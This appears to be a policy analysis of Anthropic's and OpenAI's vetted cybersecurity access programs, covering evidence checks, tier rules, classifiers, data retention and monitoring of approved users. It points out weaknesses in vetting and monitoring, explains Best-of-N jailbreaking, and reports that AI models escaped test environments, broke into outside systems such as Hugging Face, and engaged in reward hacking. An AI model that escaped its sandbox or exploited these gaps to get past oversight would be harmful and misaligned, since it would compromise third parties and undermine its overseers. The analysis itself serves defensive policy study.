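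Human review is probably limited less by cost than by the difficulty of finding reviewers who can tell a real penetration test report from an invented one, and of getting them to judge similar applicants alike. If 10,000 people applied in a year and each application took an hour, about six full-time reviewers could handle them. Automated checks are faster and more consistent, but an attacker who discovers how to pass one can probably do it again under another name. Publishing the criteria creates a similar problem, because it shows dishonest firms as well as honest ones what to collect.

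OpenAI does not expect its vetting to stop all misuse, and also relies on other safeguards. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that to widen access responsibly, the company needs more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorized. An application form can provide good evidence only about who is using the model.

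### How much each piece of evidence proves

Anthropic asks applicants to link to sources it can check independently, such as a public registry or a certification body's directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough, and the name on the evidence has to match the verified applicant's. These are good rules, but some documents on the list are still more informative than others.

Accreditation, FIRST membership and authority to assign CVE numbers are the hardest to fake, because another organization has examined the firm and can confirm its status. An attacker could hardly get any of these without building something close to a real security business or taking one over.

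A security certificate or audit report also involves an outside examiner. If the applicant uploads one that isn't publicly listed, Anthropic would need to contact the issuer to rule out forgery. Even a genuine certificate mostly shows that the organization manages its own security well, and it provides little information about the people on the red team.

Personal certifications are hard to earn honestly. The exam for OSCP, one of the certifications Anthropic accepts, requires candidates to break into test machines. Anthropic can check a certificate with the issuer, but a dishonest firm could list certified people who have never worked there. The larger problem is that the exam tests skill, so a capable attacker could also pass it.

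A CVE credit is easy to check, but one flaw in a little-used program may be enough to earn it, and AI is making flaws easier to find. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal. They used a restricted model, but even Anthropic's public models can search source code for flaws, and anyone can download open-source code. A credit was once evidence of real expertise, but it may soon show little more than that the applicant pays for an AI subscription. A long record of careful reports would be better evidence, but Anthropic's rule requires only one recent credit.

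Requiring a company to have been registered for at least a year delays attackers more than it raises their costs. Anthropic can confirm the date in a public register. The rule stops someone who has only just decided to set up a fake testing firm, but not someone who planned ahead or bought a dormant company.

Test reports and statements of work are much weaker evidence. The applicant redacts them to protect the client, which can remove the name Anthropic needs to check them. A language model can also write a plausible report in minutes. A client reference is better because Anthropic can call the client, provided it doesn't take the phone number from the application. Public information about a firm's services can be as weak as a test report if the only source is the firm's own website.

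The developer has only the applicant's word for the remaining items, which include the description of the work, the promise that background checks take place, and the confirmation that someone with authority approves each test. That confirmation matters most because permission separates a penetration test from a break-in. But Anthropic approves a team once, although each test needs separate permission from the system's owner. OpenAI's contract terms give such promises some force against a company with money and a reputation to lose, but little against a shell company that its owners can abandon.

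### A bug hunter and a young testing firm

A hypothetical bug hunter works alone and earns money from bug bounty programs. On a paid Claude plan, the bug hunter can apply to Anthropic as an individual, show a passport, describe the work and expect a decision in about two days. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty research as internal use, so the bug hunter doesn't need a second approval. A public profile on a bug bounty site would help, but if it uses a pseudonym, the bug hunter will need another way to connect it to the name on the passport.

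The bug hunter can use Defense Access to confirm that a vulnerability is real. Developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals however good their record is. Some bounty programs ask for a working demonstration of an attack, so an ordinary job could involve both kinds of work. A company might also hire the bug hunter to test its network, but that would be penetration testing for a client, which an individual can't get approval to do.

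The earlier version of the program let individuals apply for more kinds of work, though not with Mythos models. The security blogger van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes applying from a private account in September, when the portal listed basic penetration testing and red teaming as well as bug bounties. The blogger passed an ID check, filled in a form about the work, and offered a personal blog and public profiles as evidence.

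At OpenAI, the bug hunter could apply for Daybreak Blue after buying a hardware key and securing the account. If the identity check fails and the system offers no further attempt, the bug hunter has few options left, because OpenAI's support staff can't override the decision or explain the checks behind it.

A hypothetical testing firm has five employees and was registered 13 months ago. It has no accreditation and no CVE credit, so it applies for Red Team Access as a smaller firm. It needs two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report or client reference. It also has to use an Enterprise or API account and attest to background checks and control over its devices. While it waits for a decision, it can get Defense Access if it qualifies.

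Approval for Red Team Access would still not let the firm test clients' networks, which is its main job. By default, members may use the program only on their own organization's code, products and systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a separate approval as a managed service, which takes about a week. It must explain how the service works and name a company officer who signs off. Its staff must operate Claude themselves and review everything the client receives, and the client can't see the model's raw output. If the firm serves clients without this approval, Anthropic can remove it from the program.

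If the same firm had applied when it was two months old, it would have failed the one-year rule. But that rule applies only to firms without outside recognition. If one of its testers had found a flaw and secured a CVE credit in the firm's name, the firm could have applied under the other set of requirements, which doesn't include a minimum age, certified testers or client references. Anthropic could still refuse it. But under the written requirements, one of the easiest pieces of evidence to get replaces the whole list for smaller firms, and a skilled attacker with a new company could apply the same way.

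The firm's position at OpenAI is less clear. OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorization, but its onboarding guide excludes "externally offered security services", which seems to describe a testing firm's whole business. OpenAI directs companies that sell such services to its separate Daybreak Partner Program. Under the ordinary terms, the firm could probably use Daybreak to secure its own network but not to test the networks of paying clients.

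## What approval changes in the model's behaviour

A classifier can block a penetration tester's request, or the model can decline it because its developer trained it to. OpenAI calls the first a system-level message and the second a model-level refusal, and removing one leaves the other in place. A developer can therefore unlock more for approved users by relaxing the classifiers around a model that it also offers to the public, or by training a permissive model, one that refuses less in a particular field. Anthropic relies on the first method. OpenAI uses the first for Daybreak Blue and both for Daybreak Red.

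### One model under two names

Anthropic offers Claude Fable to the public and Claude Mythos to approved users. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model. The previous version's system card, a technical report on safety and capabilities, also calls them "two configurations" of one model (Anthropic, 2026). Mythos has more permissive safeguards in fields such as cybersecurity and biology.

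Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that, at launch in June, the system told users whenever it switched a sensitive request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. More than 95% of sessions involved no switch, and in those Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. On a set of offensive hacking tasks, however, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. Approval would therefore have made a very large difference to a red team's work, though none to most people's.

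Because the safeguards are separate from the model, Anthropic can lift them one field at a time. In June it removed the cybersecurity safeguards for Project Glasswing's partners, and it planned to give selected biologists the same model with the biology safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards in place. Members of the Cyber Verification Program still face the same biology safeguards as everyone else. Anthropic can also adjust the classifiers after release. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85% in testing.

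Since October, Anthropic has also varied how far it relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards by tier. All three tiers of its program include recent Mythos models, so an independent researcher with Defense Access and a red team can both use Mythos 5.2, but the researcher has tighter safeguards. Anthropic warns members of every tier that they may still encounter refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows.

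### A model trained to refuse less

OpenAI's test of advanced cybersecurity requests shows that relaxing the classifiers alone may achieve little. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests under default safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, because the model itself still declined nearly all of them even when the classifiers no longer blocked them. GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier permissive model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

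The requests in the test mostly belong to the upper tier, so these figures are not a fair measure of Blue's usefulness. A fair test would use malware analysis and other defensive work, but OpenAI published no completion rate for those tasks.

Training a separate model also lets the developer improve its skills. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every cybersecurity test. It then trained GPT-5.6-Cyber on specialized tasks as well, with mixed results. The new model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding severe new vulnerabilities and at turning known ones into working exploits. It did worse on a test that also graded written reports. OpenAI attributes this to the model sometimes writing shorter reports. On a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 turns, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did best, though the gap narrowed when OpenAI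 allowed 600.

GPT-6 Cyber appears to be a larger step. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes it as a version of GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's general-purpose models. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI found it outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. An approved organization therefore gets a model that is both more capable at cybersecurity and less likely to refuse, which makes a false acceptance more harmful.

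A permissive model that can act on its own also has to stay within its instructions. Over the summer, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's customer vetting could not have prevented this, because no dishonest customer was involved. Johnson reports that OpenAI included a simulation of the incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, to teach the model which systems it may and may not touch. OpenAI had advised customers using GPT-5.6-Cyber to run it in an isolated environment and to specify which systems and actions they had authorized.

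The two methods also create different amounts of work. Anthropic can test one model and then several settings of its safeguards. OpenAI had to evaluate GPT-5.6-Cyber separately before launch because the extra training could have pushed its hacking ability over the company's "Critical" threshold, though it did not. Permissive models also go out of date. OpenAI will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on February 1, 2027, and its remaining users have to move to another model by then.

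### An exploit demonstration at three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI published examples of how its models responded to two linked requests at three levels of access. The first request was for a working demonstration of an attack on a published vulnerability, with documentation. The second was to try that attack on a live target.

| Request | GPT-5.5, default safeguards | GPT-5.5 with trusted access | GPT-5.5-Cyber |
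|---|---|---|---|
| Build and document the demonstration | A classifier flagged the chat, or the model declined and offered defensive tools | Completed it | No example given |
| Try it on a live target | No example given | Declined and offered a defensive check | Built the live test and broke into a test service with it |

The first column shows both kinds of obstacle. In one version, the system stopped the chat and pointed the user to the application form. In the other, the model itself refused the exploit request and suggested alternatives, such as a scanner for affected software versions.

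The lower approved level lets users demonstrate an attack, and the upper level also lets them carry one out against a running system. This division is sensible, since a demonstration on the tester's own machine harms nobody. But the request to attack a running system contained no evidence that the user had permission. The model declined it at the lower level, while at the upper level OpenAI relied on its earlier vetting and the customer's promise to attack only authorized systems. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show where it meant to draw the lines but not how consistently the models keep to them.

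### Which models each OpenAI tier unlocks

By late November, OpenAI had many more models, and the effect of approval depended on which one the user chose. The table is based on OpenAI's customer overview. "Standard" covers unapproved users and approved users who have Daybreak turned off.

| Model | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Default safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
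| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Default safeguards | Default safeguards, with one exception | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Default safeguards | Default safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval for this model |

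Blue users whose organization also has approval for Red are the exception. They can get reduced refusals on the three models in the second row, but not on the GPT-6.2 models.

The newest general models keep their default safeguards under Blue. This matters most to individuals, who can't apply for Red. A solo bug hunter with Blue access must choose between GPT-6.2 Astra, which will block much of the work, and an older or smaller model that will block less. OpenAI says it is working to reduce Astra's refusals for Blue users.

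Anthropic's tiers offer the same models with different safeguards, while OpenAI's tiers offer different models. Anthropic's approach gives solo researchers a stronger model, but it depends more heavily on classifiers to separate defensive requests from offensive ones, which is the hardest task for classifiers. OpenAI can keep its strongest models' offensive skills away from individuals without making that distinction on every request, but only if the default safeguards hold.

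### From approval to an answer

Suppose a bank's red team has approval for Daybreak Red, and one of its testers sends a request to GPT-6 Cyber through the API. Several conditions have to hold before the tester gets an answer:

1. OpenAI has approved the bank for Daybreak Red and, separately, for GPT-6 Cyber.
2. An owner of the bank's API organization has turned on Daybreak Red for a particular project. The person who runs the project can't do this alone, and OpenAI doesn't allow it at all for the default project.
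3. The tester's program uses an API key from that project and connects from a network address on the approved list.
4. The request includes a setting that asks for Daybreak Red.
5. The request names GPT-6 Cyber as the model. Asking for Daybreak Red doesn't switch the model, and naming the model doesn't grant access to it.
6. Neither the remaining classifiers nor the model's own training stops the answer.

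Approval satisfies only the first condition. OpenAI leaves every Daybreak control off until the customer turns it on, so the bank's testers will notice no difference on the day it receives its welcome email. If the tester omits the setting from a request to GPT-6.1 Terra, the model answers under default safeguards, even though the bank is approved and the project is switched on.

The steps are similar in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for people who log in with a ChatGPT account. A workspace owner gives Daybreak to chosen roles, and each user then has to turn on a switch, also off by default, before making a request.

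These steps are tedious, but they keep reduced refusals out of projects that don't need them. The same bank might run a customer service chatbot through its OpenAI account. If approval took effect everywhere, anyone using the chatbot could get a model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI therefore tells companies to enable Daybreak only in projects that serve their own staff.

The number of settings makes a refusal hard to interpret. The tester may have used the wrong key, forgotten a setting, or asked for something that OpenAI blocks even for Red users. OpenAI suggests that organizations check their setup with the first request from its May comparison, run only on a local machine, but warns that a refusal still doesn't prove that access is missing.

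Anthropic's business customers go through similar steps. In the Claude Console, where developers manage API use, an administrator assigns the program to a workspace other than the default one. On the Enterprise plan, the administrator assigns it to a role. But on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, approval takes effect automatically. On a Team plan it applies to every user, and the administrator can't narrow it. That is convenient for a small security firm, but it also reduces refusals for users who do no security work. Anthropic limits the risk by offering these plans only Defense Access.

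### What stays forbidden in every tier

Even a team with permission to attack a power grid may not use Claude to cause physical damage. In every tier, Anthropic also bans mass destruction of data or devices, and any request in which the user states a malicious intent. That last rule will catch careless attackers, but not those who hide their intent.

Most of Anthropic's list concerns the damage an attack does, while OpenAI draws its line mainly by permission. OpenAI's abuse policy forbids users to compromise a computer system's security, which covers dual-use work done with malicious intent, without authorization or beyond its authorized scope. The same technique can therefore be permitted while a client's contract is in force and forbidden after it expires. A classifier has no access to the contract, so OpenAI has to enforce much of this rule through its terms and later monitoring.

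In May, OpenAI said that even for users with trusted access, its safeguards would continue to block credential theft, stealth, malware deployment and the exploitation of other people's systems. The limits for Red users seemed to have changed by August, when OpenAI published an example in which a user asked for a tool to get around the protection on login data stored by a web browser. GPT-5.6 Sol refused under both default safeguards and Blue, and GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, but GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Such tools are used both by thieves and by red teams in authorized tests. The example suggests that at the upper tier, OpenAI now prohibits credential theft but does not necessarily prohibit building tools that could be used for it.

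OpenAI also wrote in August that Blue removes the system-level guardrails. But according to its help pages from November, the system may still block or slow a request after approval, or reroute it, sometimes to a different model, and some safeguards can apply even under Red. Customers would be unwise to plan a project assuming that approval removes every restriction.

### Where approved users may use the access

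Both companies try to stop approved access from spreading to people they haven't vetted. OpenAI limits Daybreak to the customer's own staff and internal security work, so the customer may not resell the access, build it into a product or pass outsiders' requests through it.

Anthropic ties each approval to one organization, and it counts a company's Claude and Console accounts as separate organizations. It advises companies with several tiers to keep each tier in its own workspace, role or cloud account. Specialized Access should go only to the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and employees who do no security work should not have access to any tier.

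Anthropic enforces the seat limits of the two upper tiers fairly strictly. Only members of the team named in the application may have a seat. In the Console, every organization administrator also takes up a seat, even if they do no testing. If a company exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies again. A large company's administrators could take up a good share of the 25 seats in Specialized Access, so it has a reason to cut their number, which would also be good security practice.

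By default, Anthropic's approval covers only internal use, which includes independent bug bounty research but not work for customers. To sell something to customers, members need a further approval for each service or product:

| What the member sells | How customers can use it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | They receive finished work that the member's staff have reviewed | Open for applications |
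| Constrained product | They use a defensive tool but can't direct the model or see its raw output | Open for applications under Defense Access, with data retention |
| Unconstrained product | They can, for example, prompt the model themselves | Not yet available |

The rules become stricter as customers get more direct access to the model. A customer who can type prompts is in effect a new user whom Anthropic has never checked, and one such product could have thousands of them. A customer who only receives a reviewed report can't steer the model. The member firm could still pass the report to the wrong client, but Anthropic would at least know which firm to ask.

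### A finer division by content

All of these arrangements apply one setting to a whole field of work. In 2025, before either company's cybersecurity program began, Wybitul proposed a system that would check credentials separately for each type of content. The developer and outside experts would sort sensitive material into categories by topic and risk, and decide which credential a user needs for each. Whenever the model produced an answer, the system would identify its category and check whether the user had that credential. Wybitul gives an example from the biology of pathogens:

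| Risk | Example | What the user must show |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Basic knowledge | Nothing |
| Moderate | Methods for CRISPR, a gene-editing technique | Identity |
| High | Viral surface proteins | Biosafety certification |

The sorting is the difficult part because existing safety rules mostly classify whole organisms or compounds. Experts would have to break the work on each one into smaller pieces of knowledge and judge how often each piece is used for harmless and for harmful purposes. Wybitul points out that the Chemical Weapons Convention already does something like this by listing the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. But some harmful projects may require only knowledge that ordinary researchers also need. The developer could restrict that knowledge only by demanding credentials from many innocent people.

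Wybitul would use existing systems for the checks. An identity service costs under $2 per user and would mainly serve to deter some people and leave a record for investigators. High-risk categories would require something closer to a government certificate for work with dangerous pathogens.

The system's response would depend on its confidence that an answer belonged to a restricted category. If confidence were high, it would refuse and tell the user which credential was missing. In a borderline case, it might write the answer but log the exchange and review the text again before showing it. OpenAI's default response in the May comparison, which sent the user to an application form, resembles the high-confidence refusal.

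Wybitul considers three ways to detect the category. One is to train a separate model for each level of access and leave the restricted knowledge out of the lower ones. An attacker can't extract knowledge that a model doesn't have, but the developer might need dozens of models. Another is to use classifiers that read the model's output, which is closest to what developers already do. Classifiers have to be fast, so they are often less capable than the model they monitor, and an attacker can exploit that difference.

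The third design, Wybitul's own, would keep the knowledge for each restricted category in its own small part of the model, called an expert module. The developer would first remove the restricted knowledge from a model, then train a new model to imitate the resulting model, with an empty module added for each category. During this training, examples about virology, for instance, would change only the virology module. When a question required that knowledge, the module would switch on. A separate program would detect this, check the user's credentials, and stop the answer if the user lacked the required one. An attacker who kept the module off would avoid detection but also lose access to the knowledge inside it.

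Nobody had tested the expert-module design when Wybitul proposed it, and Wybitul concedes that there was no evidence that any of the three designs could sort content by risk. The expert-module design also assumes that training can confine knowledge to one part of a model without leaving useful traces elsewhere. This is a demanding assumption for virology, which overlaps with a lot of ordinary biology.

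Wybitul estimates from data on the use of Claude that about 0.85% of all requests would need verification, even if the developer crudely demanded it for every question about pathogens. That seems tolerable for the average user, but the burden would fall almost entirely on biologists and health workers. The same reasoning would be less reassuring in cybersecurity, where sensitive questions are a routine part of many programmers' work.

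OpenAI's separate cybersecurity models look like the first of Wybitul's designs, but they lack its main advantage because the public models still have much of the restricted skill. GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on the harder exploit test. An attacker who gets past the public model's safeguards can therefore get much of what approval would unlock.

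## Monitoring approved users and withdrawing access

Access can be misused even after a developer correctly approves a red team. Someone may steal a tester's login, or a tester may decide to sell what they find with the model. The team's staff may also change. Anthropic lets administrators add people to an approved team without a new application, up to the tier's seat limit, so the people using the access may gradually differ from those Anthropic assessed.

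Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some recent misuse of AI models involved enterprise customers' stolen credentials. Such misuse is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behavior, because the accounts are genuine.

### From a log to a removal

Suppose a thief takes over a tester's account and starts asking for ways into a hospital's network. To catch this, the developer needs a record of the requests and answers. An automated system flags suspicious exchanges, and a human reviewer decides whether each flag is right. If the reviewer confirms the flag, the developer restricts the account or removes it from the tier.

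By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days. These logs can contain prompts, answers and classifier results. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. It also requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program who doesn't have an exemption.

Both companies use automated systems to look for signs of misuse. Johnson reported that OpenAI set GPT-6 Cyber to check in with the company more often when a user makes a high-risk request.

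According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its employees can read a retained conversation by default. If a conversation is flagged, a small group of approved reviewers can read it, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

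A developer that is unsure about a flag can restrict a user without removing them. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw an organization's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies.

A developer can remove a user from a tier without closing the user's whole account. According to OpenAI, individuals who lose Daybreak keep their ChatGPT accounts and chats but may have to apply again, even if OpenAI removed them by mistake. For the developer, the main limitation of removal is that it stops only future requests, so a thief using the account keeps any exploit the model has already written.

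### Why the developer wants to keep the data

A classifier that checks one request at a time can miss an attack that is obvious from many requests together. Anthropic gives the example of Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. If each variation had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 500 would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one answer.

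A developer could catch that attacker without keeping any conversations, by counting how often the classifier blocks requests from each account. That wouldn't work against someone whose requests all look harmless individually, because none of them would be blocked. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes an example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. An automated system has to compare the conversations to find the pattern, so somebody has to store them.

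The thirty-day retention period is also a compromise. An attacker who spreads a project over three months could keep its parts from appearing in the same window. Longer retention would catch more such projects, but it would also expose more data in a breach.

### The conflict with zero data retention

Many businesses had bought access under zero data retention, which means the developer doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. Banks, law firms and drug companies often want this because rules or contracts limit who may see their information. Security teams have a similar reason, since their requests may describe unfixed flaws.

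Anthropic ended the zero-retention option by default for its most capable models on June 9, 2026, when it released Fable 5. The change covers the public Fable models and the restricted Mythos models. It made little difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, but businesses had to turn on retention or stay with older models. Anthropic had expected the change to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted by Channel Insider.

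It has since made exceptions. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that eligible organizations can temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention for their internal business applications. The classifiers still check each request as it arrives, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse. An organization with an exemption for Fable or Mythos models can also use every model in the Cyber Verification Program for internal work without retention.

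Anthropic's models could refuse fewer requests from an exempt bank's red team while Anthropic keeps no history in which to find a slow attack. The bank is presumably a much safer customer than an unknown testing firm and probably monitors its own staff, but a thief who stole a tester's login would receive the same treatment.

Anthropic intends Enterprise Frontier Safeguards to replace the temporary exemptions. It developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. A customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff review them, so no Anthropic employee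 has to read the data.

Sending flags to the customer is a good way to catch a thief or a rogue employee, because the customer wants to catch them and knows what its staff should be doing. It is poor protection against a dishonest customer, because criminals who set up a testing firm and got it approved would receive the flags themselves. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify what Anthropic would learn from a flag, so a lot depends on how carefully it chooses who may use the system.

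OpenAI announced its own system, Private Safety Processing, in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related interactions. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys only the customer controls. When the system detects a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the alert's category and severity.

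OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the customer, so a criminal firm couldn't simply ignore its own alerts. But OpenAI's staff can't read the flagged content to check whether the alert is right. An alert about exploit development might be quite informative for an ordinary business, but it is less so for an approved red team, whose job is to develop exploits. The customer can share the relevant conversations to appeal or to clear up a misunderstanding, and an honest team would often have good reason to do so, though some teams will have promised their clients not to.

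OpenAI now requires customers to set up Private Safety Processing if they want to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. To investigate or prevent severe risks, it can also apply a stronger measure called Safety Retention, which withdraws zero data retention on certain models from a specific customer and lets OpenAI staff read content that its classifiers flag. OpenAI must first notify the customer in writing. A customer who is misusing a model could respond by stopping, which would end the misuse but leave investigators with little to read.

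| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who gets the flags | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Anthropic's temporary exemption | Nobody, once the model has answered | Anthropic, from checks on requests as they arrive | Nobody, since no stored copy exists |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer | The customer's staff |
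| OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | The customer, or OpenAI without the keys | The customer in full, OpenAI by category and severity | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI reviewers |

### Why Amazon Bedrock was a problem

Many companies use Claude through a cloud provider, which puts a third party between Anthropic and the data. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, the retained data stays with Amazon. By default, the Cyber Verification Program requires that people can review automated flags, which Bedrock did not yet support in October 2026. Anthropic therefore limited the program on Bedrock to organizations exempt from data retention.

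Customers with an exemption from data retention could join, even though customers who let Amazon keep their data couldn't, because the exemption also removes the need for human review. Anthropic gives it only to organizations it considers eligible. A customer without an exemption would have had a log and automated flags, but no Anthropic reviewer could have checked whether a flag came from a real attack or a routine test.

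Google's Agent Platform, a comparable service, also keeps retained data in Google's cloud. But program members can turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use, so all three tiers are available there. Anthropic plans to open the program to Bedrock customers who use Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Those customers' own staff could then review the flags. This would provide the required human review without giving Anthropic's staff access to the data.

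### The dispute over Daybreak Blue data

Individual users of Daybreak Blue have fewer protections than businesses. OpenAI's zero data retention never applied to consumer ChatGPT plans, and Private Safety Processing doesn't cover them either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Until autumn 2026, though, these users could expect OpenAI not to train models on their work, because Daybreak required them to turn on the stricter login setting, which automatically switched off the option to "improve the model for everyone".

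AI Founders' *OpenAI's Daybreak Blue U-Turn Shows the Toggle Was Never Your Contract* (2026) reports that OpenAI emailed users on October 30 about a change to how it used their data. Starting November 29, the company would use Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models, including to help strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse", even if the user had switched training off. Business and enterprise accounts were exempt.

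The email angered many security researchers. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen*, explains that sessions can contain details of unpublished, unpatched vulnerabilities, often from work for clients. Researchers who have promised a client confidentiality can't hand over those details for training. Johnson reported that others worried OpenAI would use their work to train models that compete with their businesses.

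Within hours, OpenAI promised these users a separate way to opt out and said it would share details shortly before November 29. It kept the right to use interactions for safety purposes if a safety review flagged them. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, later told Johnson that the company would use the data to prevent abuse, not to train on defenders' work. He said Daybreak users often do higher-risk work, so OpenAI wanted to make clear that it could use their data specifically for safety.

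That is narrower than the email, which gave strengthening safeguards as only one example of improving the models. The distinction is also blurry, because a developer can improve a misuse classifier by training it on real sessions, and a client whose unpublished flaw ends up in the training data may not care which model learned from it. OpenAI has a good safety reason to learn from flagged sessions, since they are probably its best examples of how people misuse approved access. Its reason for using everyone else's sessions is much weaker, and it added the opt-out only after users complained. If researchers stop trusting the arrangement, some will keep their most sensitive work out of Daybreak or take it to an open-weight model, where OpenAI can't monitor it.

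### When a permitted test looks like an attack

A working exploit and a list of a hospital's servers would be strong evidence of an attack if they came from an ordinary user, but a red team may produce both in its routine work. The monitor therefore has to find a few bad users among many good ones who do similar things.

Suppose 500 organizations have upper-tier access and thieves have taken over accounts at two of them. A monitor flags both, but it also wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so reviewers have 27 organizations to check and 25 are false alarms. If the developer removed all 27 automatically, it would interrupt 25 legitimate security teams, but if it waited for a person to check each one, the thieves would have more time to use the stolen accounts.

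Monitoring usually can't show whether the owner of the target agreed to the test. For in-house and government red teams, Anthropic relies on the promise these teams made when they applied, and its published rules don't require proof for each target. A developer could ask a company to prove that it controls a web domain by publishing a code there, and ask a testing firm to upload a statement from its client listing the permitted addresses and dates. The monitor would then flag work against any other target.

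This would catch a thief who used a bank's account to attack a hospital if the developer could see the target, but often it can't. A user can paste in code without revealing where it runs, or give the hospital's server a different name. Many internal networks reuse the same private addresses, so 10.0.0.5 could belong to the tester's own laboratory or to a victim. Some clients will not want their names on a developer's list. Proof of authorization would therefore work best when the model itself connects to the target, though an attacker could still send the connection through another machine.

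The developer can also compare a user's requests with the purpose stated in their application, which is most useful for teams with a narrow job. If a power company's red team starts studying hospital payment systems, the developer has reason to ask why, but a testing firm might do the same because it has a new client. Changes in working hours, location or request volume may reveal a stolen account even when the requests themselves look normal.

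Some conduct is suspicious whatever the contract says. A tester normally stops after demonstrating access, while a criminal may destroy data or demand a ransom, both of which Anthropic forbids in every tier. But Red Team Access also covers adversary emulation, in which testers imitate a known group of attackers. The early stages of a real attack are therefore hard to tell from a test, and the attacker may have broken into the system before the difference is clear.

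The target's owner could settle the question, because the owner knows who has permission. Anthropic's guide to its program doesn't describe a way for owners to report an attack by an approved user. Such a channel would be useful but slow, because the owner would first have to notice the break-in, suspect that the attacker used a particular developer's model, and supply enough detail for the developer to find the account. If this took two months, Anthropic would normally have deleted the conversations, unless its systems had already flagged them. A report would then help mainly if the attacker was still using the account.

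### When the model exceeds its instructions

Vetting users doesn't address the risk that a model will go beyond what an honest user authorized. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models entered real outside systems during tests. Anthropic reported three such incidents on July 30, and OpenAI said its models that broke into Hugging Face started from an environment with no direct internet access. The same could happen to an approved customer during a legitimate test, with the model attacking the wrong company even though the tester is verified and the contract is signed. Besides training GPT-6 Cyber on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI worked to reduce "reward hacking", in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task, and added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model, Johnson reported. OpenAI also urges Daybreak customers who use Codex to turn on a mode that reviews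 actions requiring elevated permissions before they run and can block destructive ones. For this risk, checking an action beforehand is more useful than withdrawing access afterwards, because the customer did nothing wrong and the other company's systems are already compromised.

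## Access tiers for biology

A company can usually recover from a cyberattack by shutting the intruder out, repairing the flaw and restoring its data from backups. Nobody can reverse the release of an infectious pathogen this way, because the pathogen spreads from person to person. Biological attacks have been much rarer than cyberattacks, but the worst could kill millions of people. A developer therefore has more reason to tolerate false rejections in biology than in cybersecurity, even though some of the researchers it refuses will be working on vaccines.

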